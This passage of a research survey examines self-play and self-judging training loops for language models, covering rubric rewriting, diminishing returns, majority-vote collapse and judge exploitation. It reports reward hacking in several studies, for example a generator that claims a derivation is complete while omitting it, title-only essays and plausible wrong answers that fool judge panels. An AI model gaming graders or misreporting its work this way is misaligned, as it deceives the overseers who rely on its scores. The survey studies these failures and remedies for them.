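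In *TraceForge* (2026), the anchor is a collection of genuine reasoning texts that the generator learns to imitate. The critic learns to tell genuine texts from generated ones, so its training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of quality. Generated texts that the critic mistakes for genuine become its next training examples, and those it catches become losing examples for the generator. The paper first tried a critic smaller than the generator, but it learned shortcuts and gave the generator nothing useful to learn from. After five rounds with a critic at least as large as the generator, a separate judge gave the generated texts an average authenticity score of 0.68, slightly above the 0.66 for genuine ones. Using the critic to pick the best of four generated texts raised the average to 0.82. An imitation can't be more authentic than the original, so by then the score was measuring something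 other than authenticity.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

A judge can also change while its weights stay fixed. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization, in which a second model rewrites the judge's prompt while the generator trains. When the task is essay writing, it does this every ten batches. It reads a sample of essays with their marks and the current rubric, looks for marks that the essays didn't deserve, and adds or refines criteria to correct them. It proposes one revision for each sampled essay, then merges the revisions into a new rubric.

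The generator was Qwen2-1.5B, and the judge and the rewriting model were versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 or 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the finished essays in pairs and produced ratings like those in chess:

| Judge | Rewritten rubric | Fixed basic prompt | Fixed expert prompt | Untrained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 1168 | 984 | 1084 | 794 |
| 72B | 1244 | 1111 | 706 | 889 |

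A lead of 133 points, as in the first two columns for the 72B judge, corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. The expert prompt did badly with that judge because the generator learned to submit only a title. Such tricks still appeared with rewriting, but the rewriting model could identify them and change the rubric. Later rubrics also gave the same essays lower marks than earlier ones did.

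The judge receives no reward in this method, and its standard changes only on another model's judgment. Tasks with reference solutions provide an external check. In mathematics, half the marks came from comparing the final answer with the known one, and rewriting the rubric raised accuracy only from 48.8% to 50.4%. GPT-4o judged the essays only after training, but its verdicts may be biased. On summaries of legislation, it preferred a model trained with a prompt it had helped write, even though the model trained with the rewritten rubric matched human summaries more closely. This wasn't self-play, because the judges were at least 20 times as large as the generator.

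*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) extends the approach by also updating the instructions for writing new tasks and rubrics, using a record of confirmed exploits. Only the generator's weights change.

*DynamicRubric* does train the model that writes the rubric. That model sees the current candidates before it chooses its criteria, and earns a reward for criteria that separate them. If a share v of the candidates meets a criterion, the reward is

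v × (1 − v),

averaged over the criteria by weight. A criterion that all eight letters meet earns 0, and one that four of them meet earns 0.25, the maximum.

This reward uses no ranking of the letters, so it doesn't depend on which half is better. If four letters demand a refund and four ask for a repair, a criterion that requires a refund earns 0.25, and so does one that requires a repair. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* therefore adds a second reward, based on sets of answers whose order of quality is already known from a source other than the current judge. The rubric writer doesn't see these answers, and earns more when its criteria put them in the right order.

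## Why the gains stop after a few rounds

A loop reaches *saturation* when the judge gives all the candidates the same marks and further rounds bring no gain. Rewriting the rubric or retraining the judge can delay this, but most loops reach it within a few rounds.

### Three rounds of complaint letters

Suppose 60% of a model's letters about the washing machine name no remedy, 28% demand a refund that the shop no longer owes, and 12% correctly ask for a repair or replacement. The judge doesn't apply the 30-day rule, so it accepts 90% of the letters that name a remedy, whether or not it is the right one. It accepts 30% of the letters that name none. After each round, the model trains on the accepted letters until it writes the three kinds in the same proportions as they occur among those letters.

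In the first round, the judge accepts 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of all letters as letters without a remedy, 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.252 as refund letters and 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108 as repair letters. These add up to 0.54, so the share of correct letters rises from 12% to 0.108/0.54, or 20%. Repeating the calculation gives this table:

| | No remedy | Refund | Repair or replacement | Batches of eight where every letter names a remedy |
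|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.1% |
| After round 1 | 33% | 47% | 20% | 4% |
| After round 2 | 14% | 60% | 26% | 29% |
| After round 3 | 5% | 66% | 28% | 65% |

The share of correct letters rises by 8 points in the first round, 5.7 in the second and 2.7 in the third. The judge never changes the ratio of repair letters to refund letters, which is 12 to 28, so the share of correct letters can't exceed 30%, and all later rounds together can add less than 2 points. After the third round, about two batches in three contain only letters that name a remedy, so any differences between the judge's verdicts in those batches are random. By then, the share of letters that wrongly demand a refund has more than doubled.

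*Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same limit for a model that trains on a filtered selection of its own short stories. The stories should improve until the filter can no longer separate better ones from worse ones, so the limit depends on the quality of the filter. In the letter example, a judge that applied the 30-day rule would raise the limit from 30% to 100%.

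### Repeated rounds on mathematics

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap, the improvement from filtering alone, after each round of training. They used four sizes of Qwen-1.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. The model wrote a critique of each answer, ending in a verdict of correct or incorrect, and then trained on the answers it had judged correct. At every size, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, and it didn't take noticeably longer in larger models. The same happened on competition problems.

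The 7B and 14B models gained more accuracy in the first round than the gap predicted. The extra gain came from formatting. Before training, a program that accepted the right answer in any format found more correct answers than one that required the standard format. After one round, the two programs gave the same results.

A judge that produces a larger gain at first can also stop producing gains sooner. For the 7B model, filtering by the probability of the verdict "Correct" raised average accuracy more than filtering by written verdicts, but its effect varied much more from question to question. It pushed accuracy on many questions close to 0% or 100% in a single round, and the gap then fell to almost zero.

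Repeated judging has diminishing returns even without training. When Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments between answers, each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before. Wrong answers that survive several rounds tend to contain errors the judge misses.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for two mathematics models trained repeatedly on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third iteration, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further iterations brought marginal gains or losses, which Yu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating in the labels. Three rounds isn't a fixed limit, though, since Chu and colleagues' generator kept improving for longer when they retrained its judge.

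### More correct answers, fewer solvable problems

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems at all. Researchers detect this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to a problem is correct with probability p, the expected value for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. Its pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, is 27.5%, and its pass@128, the average chance of solving each problem at least once in 128 attempts, is nearly 100%. Training then raises its success rate on the easy problem to 90% and reduces the rate on the hard one to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@128 falls to 50%. The original model does slightly better than the trained one even when each gets only three attempts per problem.

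Song and colleagues found that the 7B model's pass@k rose over successive rounds for small k and fell for large k. They suggest that the judge may fail to recognise correct answers that the model rarely gives. If so, training makes those answers even rarer, and the next round draws its candidates from a narrower range.

A reliable check doesn't prevent the loss of variety. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on their own answers to questions in common sense, mathematics and programming. They used known answers instead of a judge to identify correct outputs. They then fine-tuned on the correct outputs, used DPO on pairs of correct and wrong ones, or alternated between the two methods. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or dipped. With the alternating method, for example, Mistral-7B improved from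 61.8% to 72.8% on grade-school mathematics.

Wu and colleagues then collected the problems that a later version of Mistral-7B solved and the first fine-tuned version had missed. The first version solved nearly all of these when given up to 64 attempts. They conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce. The common-sense test is weak evidence for this because it is multiple choice, and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right option. But the mathematics and programming tests, where guessing helps far less, gave the same result.

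Over the rounds, the model's answers became more alike in wording, meaning and the equations they used, whether or not they were correct. Wu and colleagues also took models trained on grade-school problems and tested them on algebra questions at five levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning on correct answers, alone or alternating with DPO, made the models worse at algebra. DPO alone raised overall accuracy, but accuracy rose on the easier questions and fell on the hardest. Wu and colleagues call it *self-improvement reversal* when a model's benchmark scores rise while its answers become less varied and it gets worse at harder, unfamiliar problems.

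### The case against a "ChatGPT-Zero"

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Planning in LLMs: Insights from AlphaGo* suggests asking "where does improvement come from?" about any self-play method. AlphaZero improved by searching a perfect simulator. The rules of Go determine every possible game, so the program could generate new data through computation alone. A language model that trains on its own text has no such simulator for customers and shops, for example, so training can only make it more likely to give the best answers it can already produce.

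Another participant, faul_sname, accepts that this limits the gain but replies that the limit needn't be low. A model that is bad at noticing its own reasoning errors may still be able to insert a specific error into a valid argument. It can then try to recover from the error, compare its attempt with the original argument and train on the successful recoveries. The valid original makes this comparison much easier than judging an ordinary answer.

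In response, a commenter agrees that such gains are real but says they have always run out after two or three iterations. The commenter concludes that there "cannot be any ChatGPT-Zero", meaning a language model that keeps improving through self-play as AlphaZero did. The first reason given is that self-training only raises the probability of outputs the model could already produce. The second is that a model trained to give only its better outputs eventually stops recognising any as better than the rest.

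The results of Wu and colleagues support the first reason, and the vanishing gap supports the second. But the first reason sets a weaker limit than it seems to. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so its possible outputs include even a proof that it would write once in a billion attempts. Making that proof a likely answer would be a huge improvement. In practice, poor coverage may limit the gain well before the model's knowledge does. The dispute is therefore mainly about the size of the bounded gain, which depends on the model and the task.

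### When the most common answer counts as correct

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, obtained a large gain by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B mathematics problems without the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a program treated the most common final answer as correct instead of using a judge's written verdict. Reinforcement learning then trained the model with a reward of 1 for each solution that ended in this answer and 0 for the rest.

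At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't practised on. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of reinforcement learning on the true answers. With the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training on true answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving gradually.

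The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The reward doesn't discourage this, since 32 identical answers always match the majority and all receive a reward of 1.

Even without such a template, majority voting limits how accurate a model can become. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, its version of the reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem 40% of the time and two wrong answers 30% each. On a second problem, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a single wrong answer 45% of the time. Its average accuracy is 35%. If training makes the most likely answer certain, accuracy rises to 100% on the first problem and falls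 to 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. The ceiling is the share of problems on which the right answer was the most common one at the start, and a model that gives the same answer to every problem scores far below it.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that rewarding the model for varied answers can't correct a wrong majority if the reward treats all answers alike, because such a reward doesn't change how the answers rank by probability. The reward could keep the right answer to the second problem among the samples, but the wrong answer would still win the vote.

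Collapse may do less damage than the accuracy figures suggest. In experiments for *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained by majority vote learned to end their responses with a consistent wrong answer, but their reasoning remained largely structured and their scores on programming and general knowledge tests hardly changed. Models trained to maximise their own confidence did get worse at those tests when they collapsed.

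Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in accuracy when they trained a model on 30 competition problems and tested it on the same ones. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem. All 32 of its solutions to a problem then earned the same reward, so training had almost no further effect. In a large training set, the model's solutions keep disagreeing on new problems, and it can remove all the disagreement by giving the same answer to every problem.

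They also tested three ways to avoid collapse:

- **Stopping early.** A labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to identify roughly when performance peaked.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted once on every problem, and training used those answers throughout. This was more stable than updating the votes and performed about as well.
- **Choosing easier problems.** The researchers kept the third of the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most. Training on these remained stable for three full passes and reached about the level of training on true answers to the whole set.

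Freezing the labels helped here, but Chu and colleagues got better results by retraining their judge, perhaps because their new labels didn't depend on the judge's own scores. In majority voting, every update to the model also changes the labels in the model's favour. Yang and colleagues describe a safeguard that intervenes when it detects correct answers disappearing from the vote, but they note that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

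### A collapse without a judge

An unreliable judge can't explain every decline. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems. A program ran the model's code and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The share of successful attempts rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. That was a single run, but performance also rose and fell in shorter runs repeated with different random seeds, for both the 7B model and a 3B one.

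Lin used REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, and kept the tasks and grader the same throughout. According to Lin, the first steps make useful habits more common, but further steps make the model specialize in whatever happened to earn rewards, overwriting its broader programming ability.

The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the collapse. Lin compared three setups, one with no penalty and two with different kinds of penalty, and ran each for three successive stages of 50 steps. The success rate peaked at 94% or more in all nine stages but fell to 22% or less by the end of eight of them. The other stage, which had no penalty, ended at 75%. Lin suggests that the penalty tied the model to the damaged version left by the previous stage.

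Group Relative Policy Optimization helped somewhat. After ten stages of 20 steps, the 7B model averaged 20.7% with it and 11.8% with REINFORCE, but both methods lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical stage. Going back to an earlier version of the model had a larger effect in a small test. When Lin continued the long run from step 50, the success rate was 81% after another 20 steps, but it ended at zero when the run was continued from step 150.

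Exact rewards don't always lead to collapse, since Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving when it trained on true answers. But given Lin's results, a drop in quality in a self-judged loop is not enough to show that the judge caused it. Repeating the training with an external check instead of the judge would help show whether the judge or the update caused the drop.

### New tasks

When the answers to old requests no longer differ, new requests may bring the differences back, and a model can write those itself. A method called R-Zero trains one copy of a model, the questioner, to write mathematics problems and another, the solver, to answer them. The solver answers each problem several times, and the most common answer serves as the label. If a share p of the answers agrees with it, the questioner earns

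reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the batch. With eight answers, a problem earns 1 if four agree, 0.5 if six agree and 0 if all eight do. The solver then trains on problems with agreement close to one half, where its answers differ most. Unfortunately, those are also problems where the most common answer is less likely to be right, and some may be ambiguous or have no correct answer at all.

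A model can vary the wording of its tasks without varying their content. Yu and colleagues warn that models tend to write the kinds of tasks they have already mastered, so success rates stay high while training adds little. They also estimated how many distinct kinds of request appeared among 1,000 written by each of several models. The estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5 when they had no examples to work from. Prompting with a whole collection of example tasks raised it to as much as 29.1, so outside material can broaden the range of tasks a model writes.

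Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a way to detect when new tasks have stopped adding anything. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's problems and answers. They then measure how hard the next round's text is for this small model to predict:

information gain = average difficulty of the new round − average difficulty of the previous round.

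The difficulty of a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the small model gives each token. The gain is the increase in average difficulty from one round to the next, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.3 is a gain of 0.3. If the new round only repeats familiar patterns, the gain is close to zero.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B. The information gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy on separate problems peaked in round 4, and a clear decline began in round 9. Common warning signs, such as the variety of the outputs and the spread of the rewards, fluctuated without signalling the decline. They report the same pattern for five other methods. They recommend stopping once the information gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two consecutive rounds. They also give more weight in training to problems and answers that the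 small model finds unusually hard to predict.

The gain measures novelty rather than quality, since nonsense is also hard to predict. If the small model fits perfectly, the gain equals the distance between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in their variety, so a round with some new content but less variety overall can score zero. The gain is more useful as a signal to stop than as evidence that a round taught the model something true.

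A search engine can provide the facts that a closed loop lacks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, had a model search for information, write a question from what it found, and record the answer and the steps that led to it. A copy of the model, the student, then tried to answer the question n times using the same search engine. If k attempts were correct, the question earned

reward = (n − k) / (n − 1),

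or nothing if all the attempts succeeded or all failed. With eight attempts, one success earns 1 and seven earn 0.14, so this reward favours harder questions than R-Zero's does. A third copy, the teacher, could see the recorded steps and guided the student word by word.

The trained Qwen3-8B averaged 40.0% across seven question-answering tests, compared with 34.7% for Search-R1, which trains on existing questions and answers. An earlier self-play method without the teacher averaged 39.3%, so most of the advantage over Search-R1 didn't depend on the teacher. Zhang and colleagues report that the teacher made learning two to three times as efficient.

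A model trained this way could look up the Consumer Rights Act, write a question about a washing machine that broke down after 35 days, and learn a rule that wasn't in its original training data. But it can't use a search engine to find out which of two legally correct letters would persuade the shop, so it still depends on a judge for that.

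## When outputs please the judge without getting better

When training depends on a judge, a rising score from that judge can't show that the answers are improving. In the three-round example of complaint letters, the judge accepts 87% of the letters after the third round, but only 28% ask for the right remedy. In outright reward hacking, the score rises while quality doesn't improve at all.

To detect this, developers need a check that training never uses. They set aside questions with known answers, keep those answers out of every prompt and reward, and compare the judge's pass rate with true accuracy after each round. If the pass rate rises while accuracy stays level, the judge is approving more wrong answers.

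### A pass rate of 94% and an accuracy of 20%

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou made this comparison for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without seeing the correct answers. A program paired accepted answers with rejected ones, and Zhou trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds and tested the resulting models on 1,319 other questions.

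The generator had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Zhou suppressed reasoning so that the judge would have many wrong answers to accept or reject. With reasoning, the same model solves 84% of a set of variations on these problems.

Self-play raised the share of answers the judge approved from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge still approved most of the wrong answers, even though it was prompted to solve each problem independently.

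A short calculation separates the judge's two kinds of error. Let EM, for "exact match", be the share of answers that are correct, FPR the false-positive rate, and FNR the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts most correct answers and some wrong ones, so

pass rate = EM × (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) × FPR.

Subtracting EM gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR.

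Before self-play, 79.1% of answers were wrong. The judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the correct ones, so its acceptance rate exceeded the true accuracy by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 51 percentage points. Training widened this gap to 74 points. Most of the gap therefore existed before the first update, and self-play made the lenient judge's errors more frequent.

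The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, which makes FPR 1 and FNR 0. It can then be no larger than 1 − EM. Zhou calls this ceiling a falsifiable bound, but no experiment could break it, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. The experiments are informative about how close training comes to the ceiling:

| Model and task | Accuracy before self-play | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after self-play |
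|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B, GSM8K without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, variations on GSM8K with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, questions that invite misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The gap is small at high accuracy partly because the judge has few wrong answers to accept. In the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap can therefore be small even when the judge is poor, but the false-positive rate would show the problem.

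Accuracy can also be low without any artificial restriction. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems when reasoning normally. It accepted 45% of its wrong programs, which produced a gap of 27.5 points before any training.

Lin's programming models declined even under an exact grader. To test whether the judge was at fault here, Zhou trained once on the judge's verdicts and once on known answers. With the judge's verdicts, the judge's pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. With known answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the two changed by less than 1 point. The judge's reward, rather than DPO itself, therefore caused the inflated pass rate.

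After self-play, the judge accepted more of the generator's mistakes, though the generator did not make many more of them. Zhou kept the original judge fixed, and it accepted 65% of the 4B model's wrong answers before self-play and 89% after. The accepted answers were tidy solutions with wrong arithmetic, and they were shorter than before, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the change.

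Self-judging doesn't always fail this way, as Simonds and colleagues showed with the Countdown puzzle. But training can appear to work for a long time before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards when an evaluator gave favourable answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first but collapsed late in training, while the reward kept rising. Showing the evaluator the true answers to 1% or 10% of the problems prevented the collapse, so even a little outside information can help.

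### Mistakes that fool other judges

If the generator had learned only the quirks of its own judge, a different model would catch the mistakes. Zhou had other models judge the same answers, without retraining them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
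| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after self-play, including judges from other companies and one more than three times the generator's size. Lu and colleagues had found that judges from other model families detect errors better than models judging their own outputs. That advantage shrinks when training has selected for plausible errors.

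The last row shows why a panel of judges offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose half of the wrong answers are plausible and half are crude, and each of three judges accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the crude ones. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. Because the judges tend to err on the same answers, all three accept 26% of the wrong answers, or (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2, rather than the 12.5%, or 0.5³, they would accept if their errors were unrelated. If self-play then makes every wrong answer plausible, the same three judges all accept 51%.

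Zhou proves a general version. If every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, then making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the false-positive rate of any voting rule in which an extra approval never counts against an answer. The proof assumes that all the judges' verdicts depend on a single quality, plausibility. The measurements fit this assumption only loosely. The three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were unrelated.

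Training against the whole panel made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in this training, rose from 56% to 85%. Training a Qwen generator against the Llama judge alone left a gap of 40 points.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

The judge could have rejected nearly all of these answers, because Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the same problems when it works them out itself. Zhou compared three ways to make it use that ability:

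- **Recomputing.** The prompt tells the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if it is uncertain. It still accepts 71.9% of the wrong answers.
- **Committing first.** The judge sees the candidate but must write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and the candidate passes only if the two match. The judge accepts 1.2% of the wrong answers.
- **Solving blind.** The judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate, which again passes only on a match. The judge accepts about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

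If the judge reaches its answer independently, a wrong candidate can pass only when the judge happens to make the same mistake. On the problems the generator got wrong, this gives

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy at solving them.

The ceiling here is about 7%. The recomputing judge exceeds it tenfold, so the candidate must influence the solution that this judge is supposed to work out independently. The same happened with Llama-3.1-8B, whose discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91 when it committed to an answer first.

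When the judge commits to its own answer first, the reward measures agreement with a second, more careful attempt at the problem, rather than the judge's opinion of the candidate. This works well here because the judge solves 93% of the problems, while the generator, which can't reason before answering, solves 20%. A generator that reasons as well as its judge would get less information from the comparison.

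Zhou also used the blind verdicts as the training reward. Across three seeds and two rounds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so wrong answers did not inflate the reward. But accuracy stayed flat. Training on the true answers had added only 3 points, so a generator that practises on 128 questions a round without reasoning may have little room to improve under any reward. The experiment shows that the remedy prevents hacking, but not how much a model could learn from it over longer training.

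Picking the best of N outputs can exploit a judge even though it changes no weights. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked one for each. When the 1.7B model was its own judge, going from one candidate to 16 widened the gap between the judge's scores and the results of hidden unit tests from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Asking a judge to write its own solution first doesn't help if it can't solve the task. This step reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8B judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

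The wording of the judge's prompt mattered about as much. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs with different instructions, a strict one made it too harsh, with a gap of −11 points, and a lenient one made it far too generous, with a gap of 72 points.

Zhou repeated the full experiment with Gemma-3-12B as generator and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. The answers in these runs also became longer, unlike Qwen's. The other two runs showed no inflation. Whether a generator learns to exploit a judge's weakness can depend on chance in sampling and training, so one run without inflation is poor evidence that a judge is safe.

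A blind solver kept the false-positive rate near 0.5% in all three Gemma runs that used it. Two of those runs used seeds that had gone wrong under the ordinary judge. But the solver was Qwen3-4B, so this was no longer self-play. It could also write up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary Gemma judge was limited to 256. Some of its advantage may come from being able to reason at greater length.

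The method also needs a final answer that a program can match. Before reading any complaint letters, a judge could commit to the remedy the shop owes after 35 days. If the judge knows the rule, this would catch a letter that wrongly demands a refund. But it can't commit to a single correct letter, because many letters could be correct. Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work and suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric instead. Jayalath and colleagues do something similar by having their model write its own rubrics, but the model derives each rubric from the candidates, so a mistake that most candidates share could end up in the rubric.

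### Essays that only the judge liked better

For open-ended text, people have to supply the external check. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with 23 college application essays. One model played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge gave feedback and scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a human-written rubric, then the author revised the essay. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. Three people with a background in the humanities then scored each version on the same rubric, without seeing other versions of that essay.

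At first, GPT-3.5's scores as judge were close to the human scores, but it rated its revised essays much higher than people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human scores for its later versions were rising.

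A second copy of GPT-3.5 that read each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. Judging every version in a fresh prompt is a simple precaution that may be enough when the weights stay fixed, but it isn't enough in training. In Zhou's experiments, the judge saw each answer separately during training and still approved the mistakes.

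### Credit for content that isn't there

People can't rate thousands of answers at every stage of training, so later studies use stronger models instead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini applied the rubric in some runs, and the more accurate gpt-oss-120B did in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers on the same criteria, but its grades weren't used in training. This isn't self-play, because the judges are separate models, but it isolates a weakness that self-play shares.

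Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last measurement, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, the panel unanimously judged that most of what the generator was learning to get credit for was missing from its outputs. With gpt-oss-120B, a better judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with gpt-oss-120B kept improving.

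The 53,447 unearned credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion, as when a complaint letter says what the customer wants but gives no deadline. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. For example, it might treat a description of the breakdown as a request for a repair. In 29%, the judge accepted something related but different, such as a mention of consumer rights in place of the remedy the shop owes. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

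Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this in *MetaRubric* by taking 1,000 answers that a training judge had credited and having GPT-5.5 remove whatever a criterion required, leaving the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the credits it had given the intact answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini awarded 69.8%. When they removed general remarks instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits, respectively. The required content therefore affected the judges' decisions, but surprisingly little.

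Their remedy has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Combined with revised rubrics and a separate model that tests whether facts can be recovered from the answer, this scoring raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test with known answers, by 6 to 20 points over training with a fixed judge. On the hard part of HealthBench, the gain was only 2.5 to 3.2 points.

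A generator can also learn to claim that it has met the rubric. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model answered a request for a physics derivation by stating that the derivation was complete and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The answer contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. A keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of this model's science answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction not to credit mere claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

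The model had first imitated complete answers from a larger teacher that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. A second model instead learned to match the teacher's word probabilities on text it wrote itself, and then went through the same reinforcement learning. The search flagged only 1.7% of the second model's answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suggest that the first model picked up self-description from the teacher's answers and that the judge's rewards then made it more common.

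### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

Mahmoud and colleagues found that accurate grading isn't enough either. They compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before training. When the panel could see the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

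The rubrics help explain the reversal. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The researchers note that they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the reversal, which would require training again with different weights.

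*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to such a test by keeping the criteria and changing how their scores are combined. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be lost in the text.

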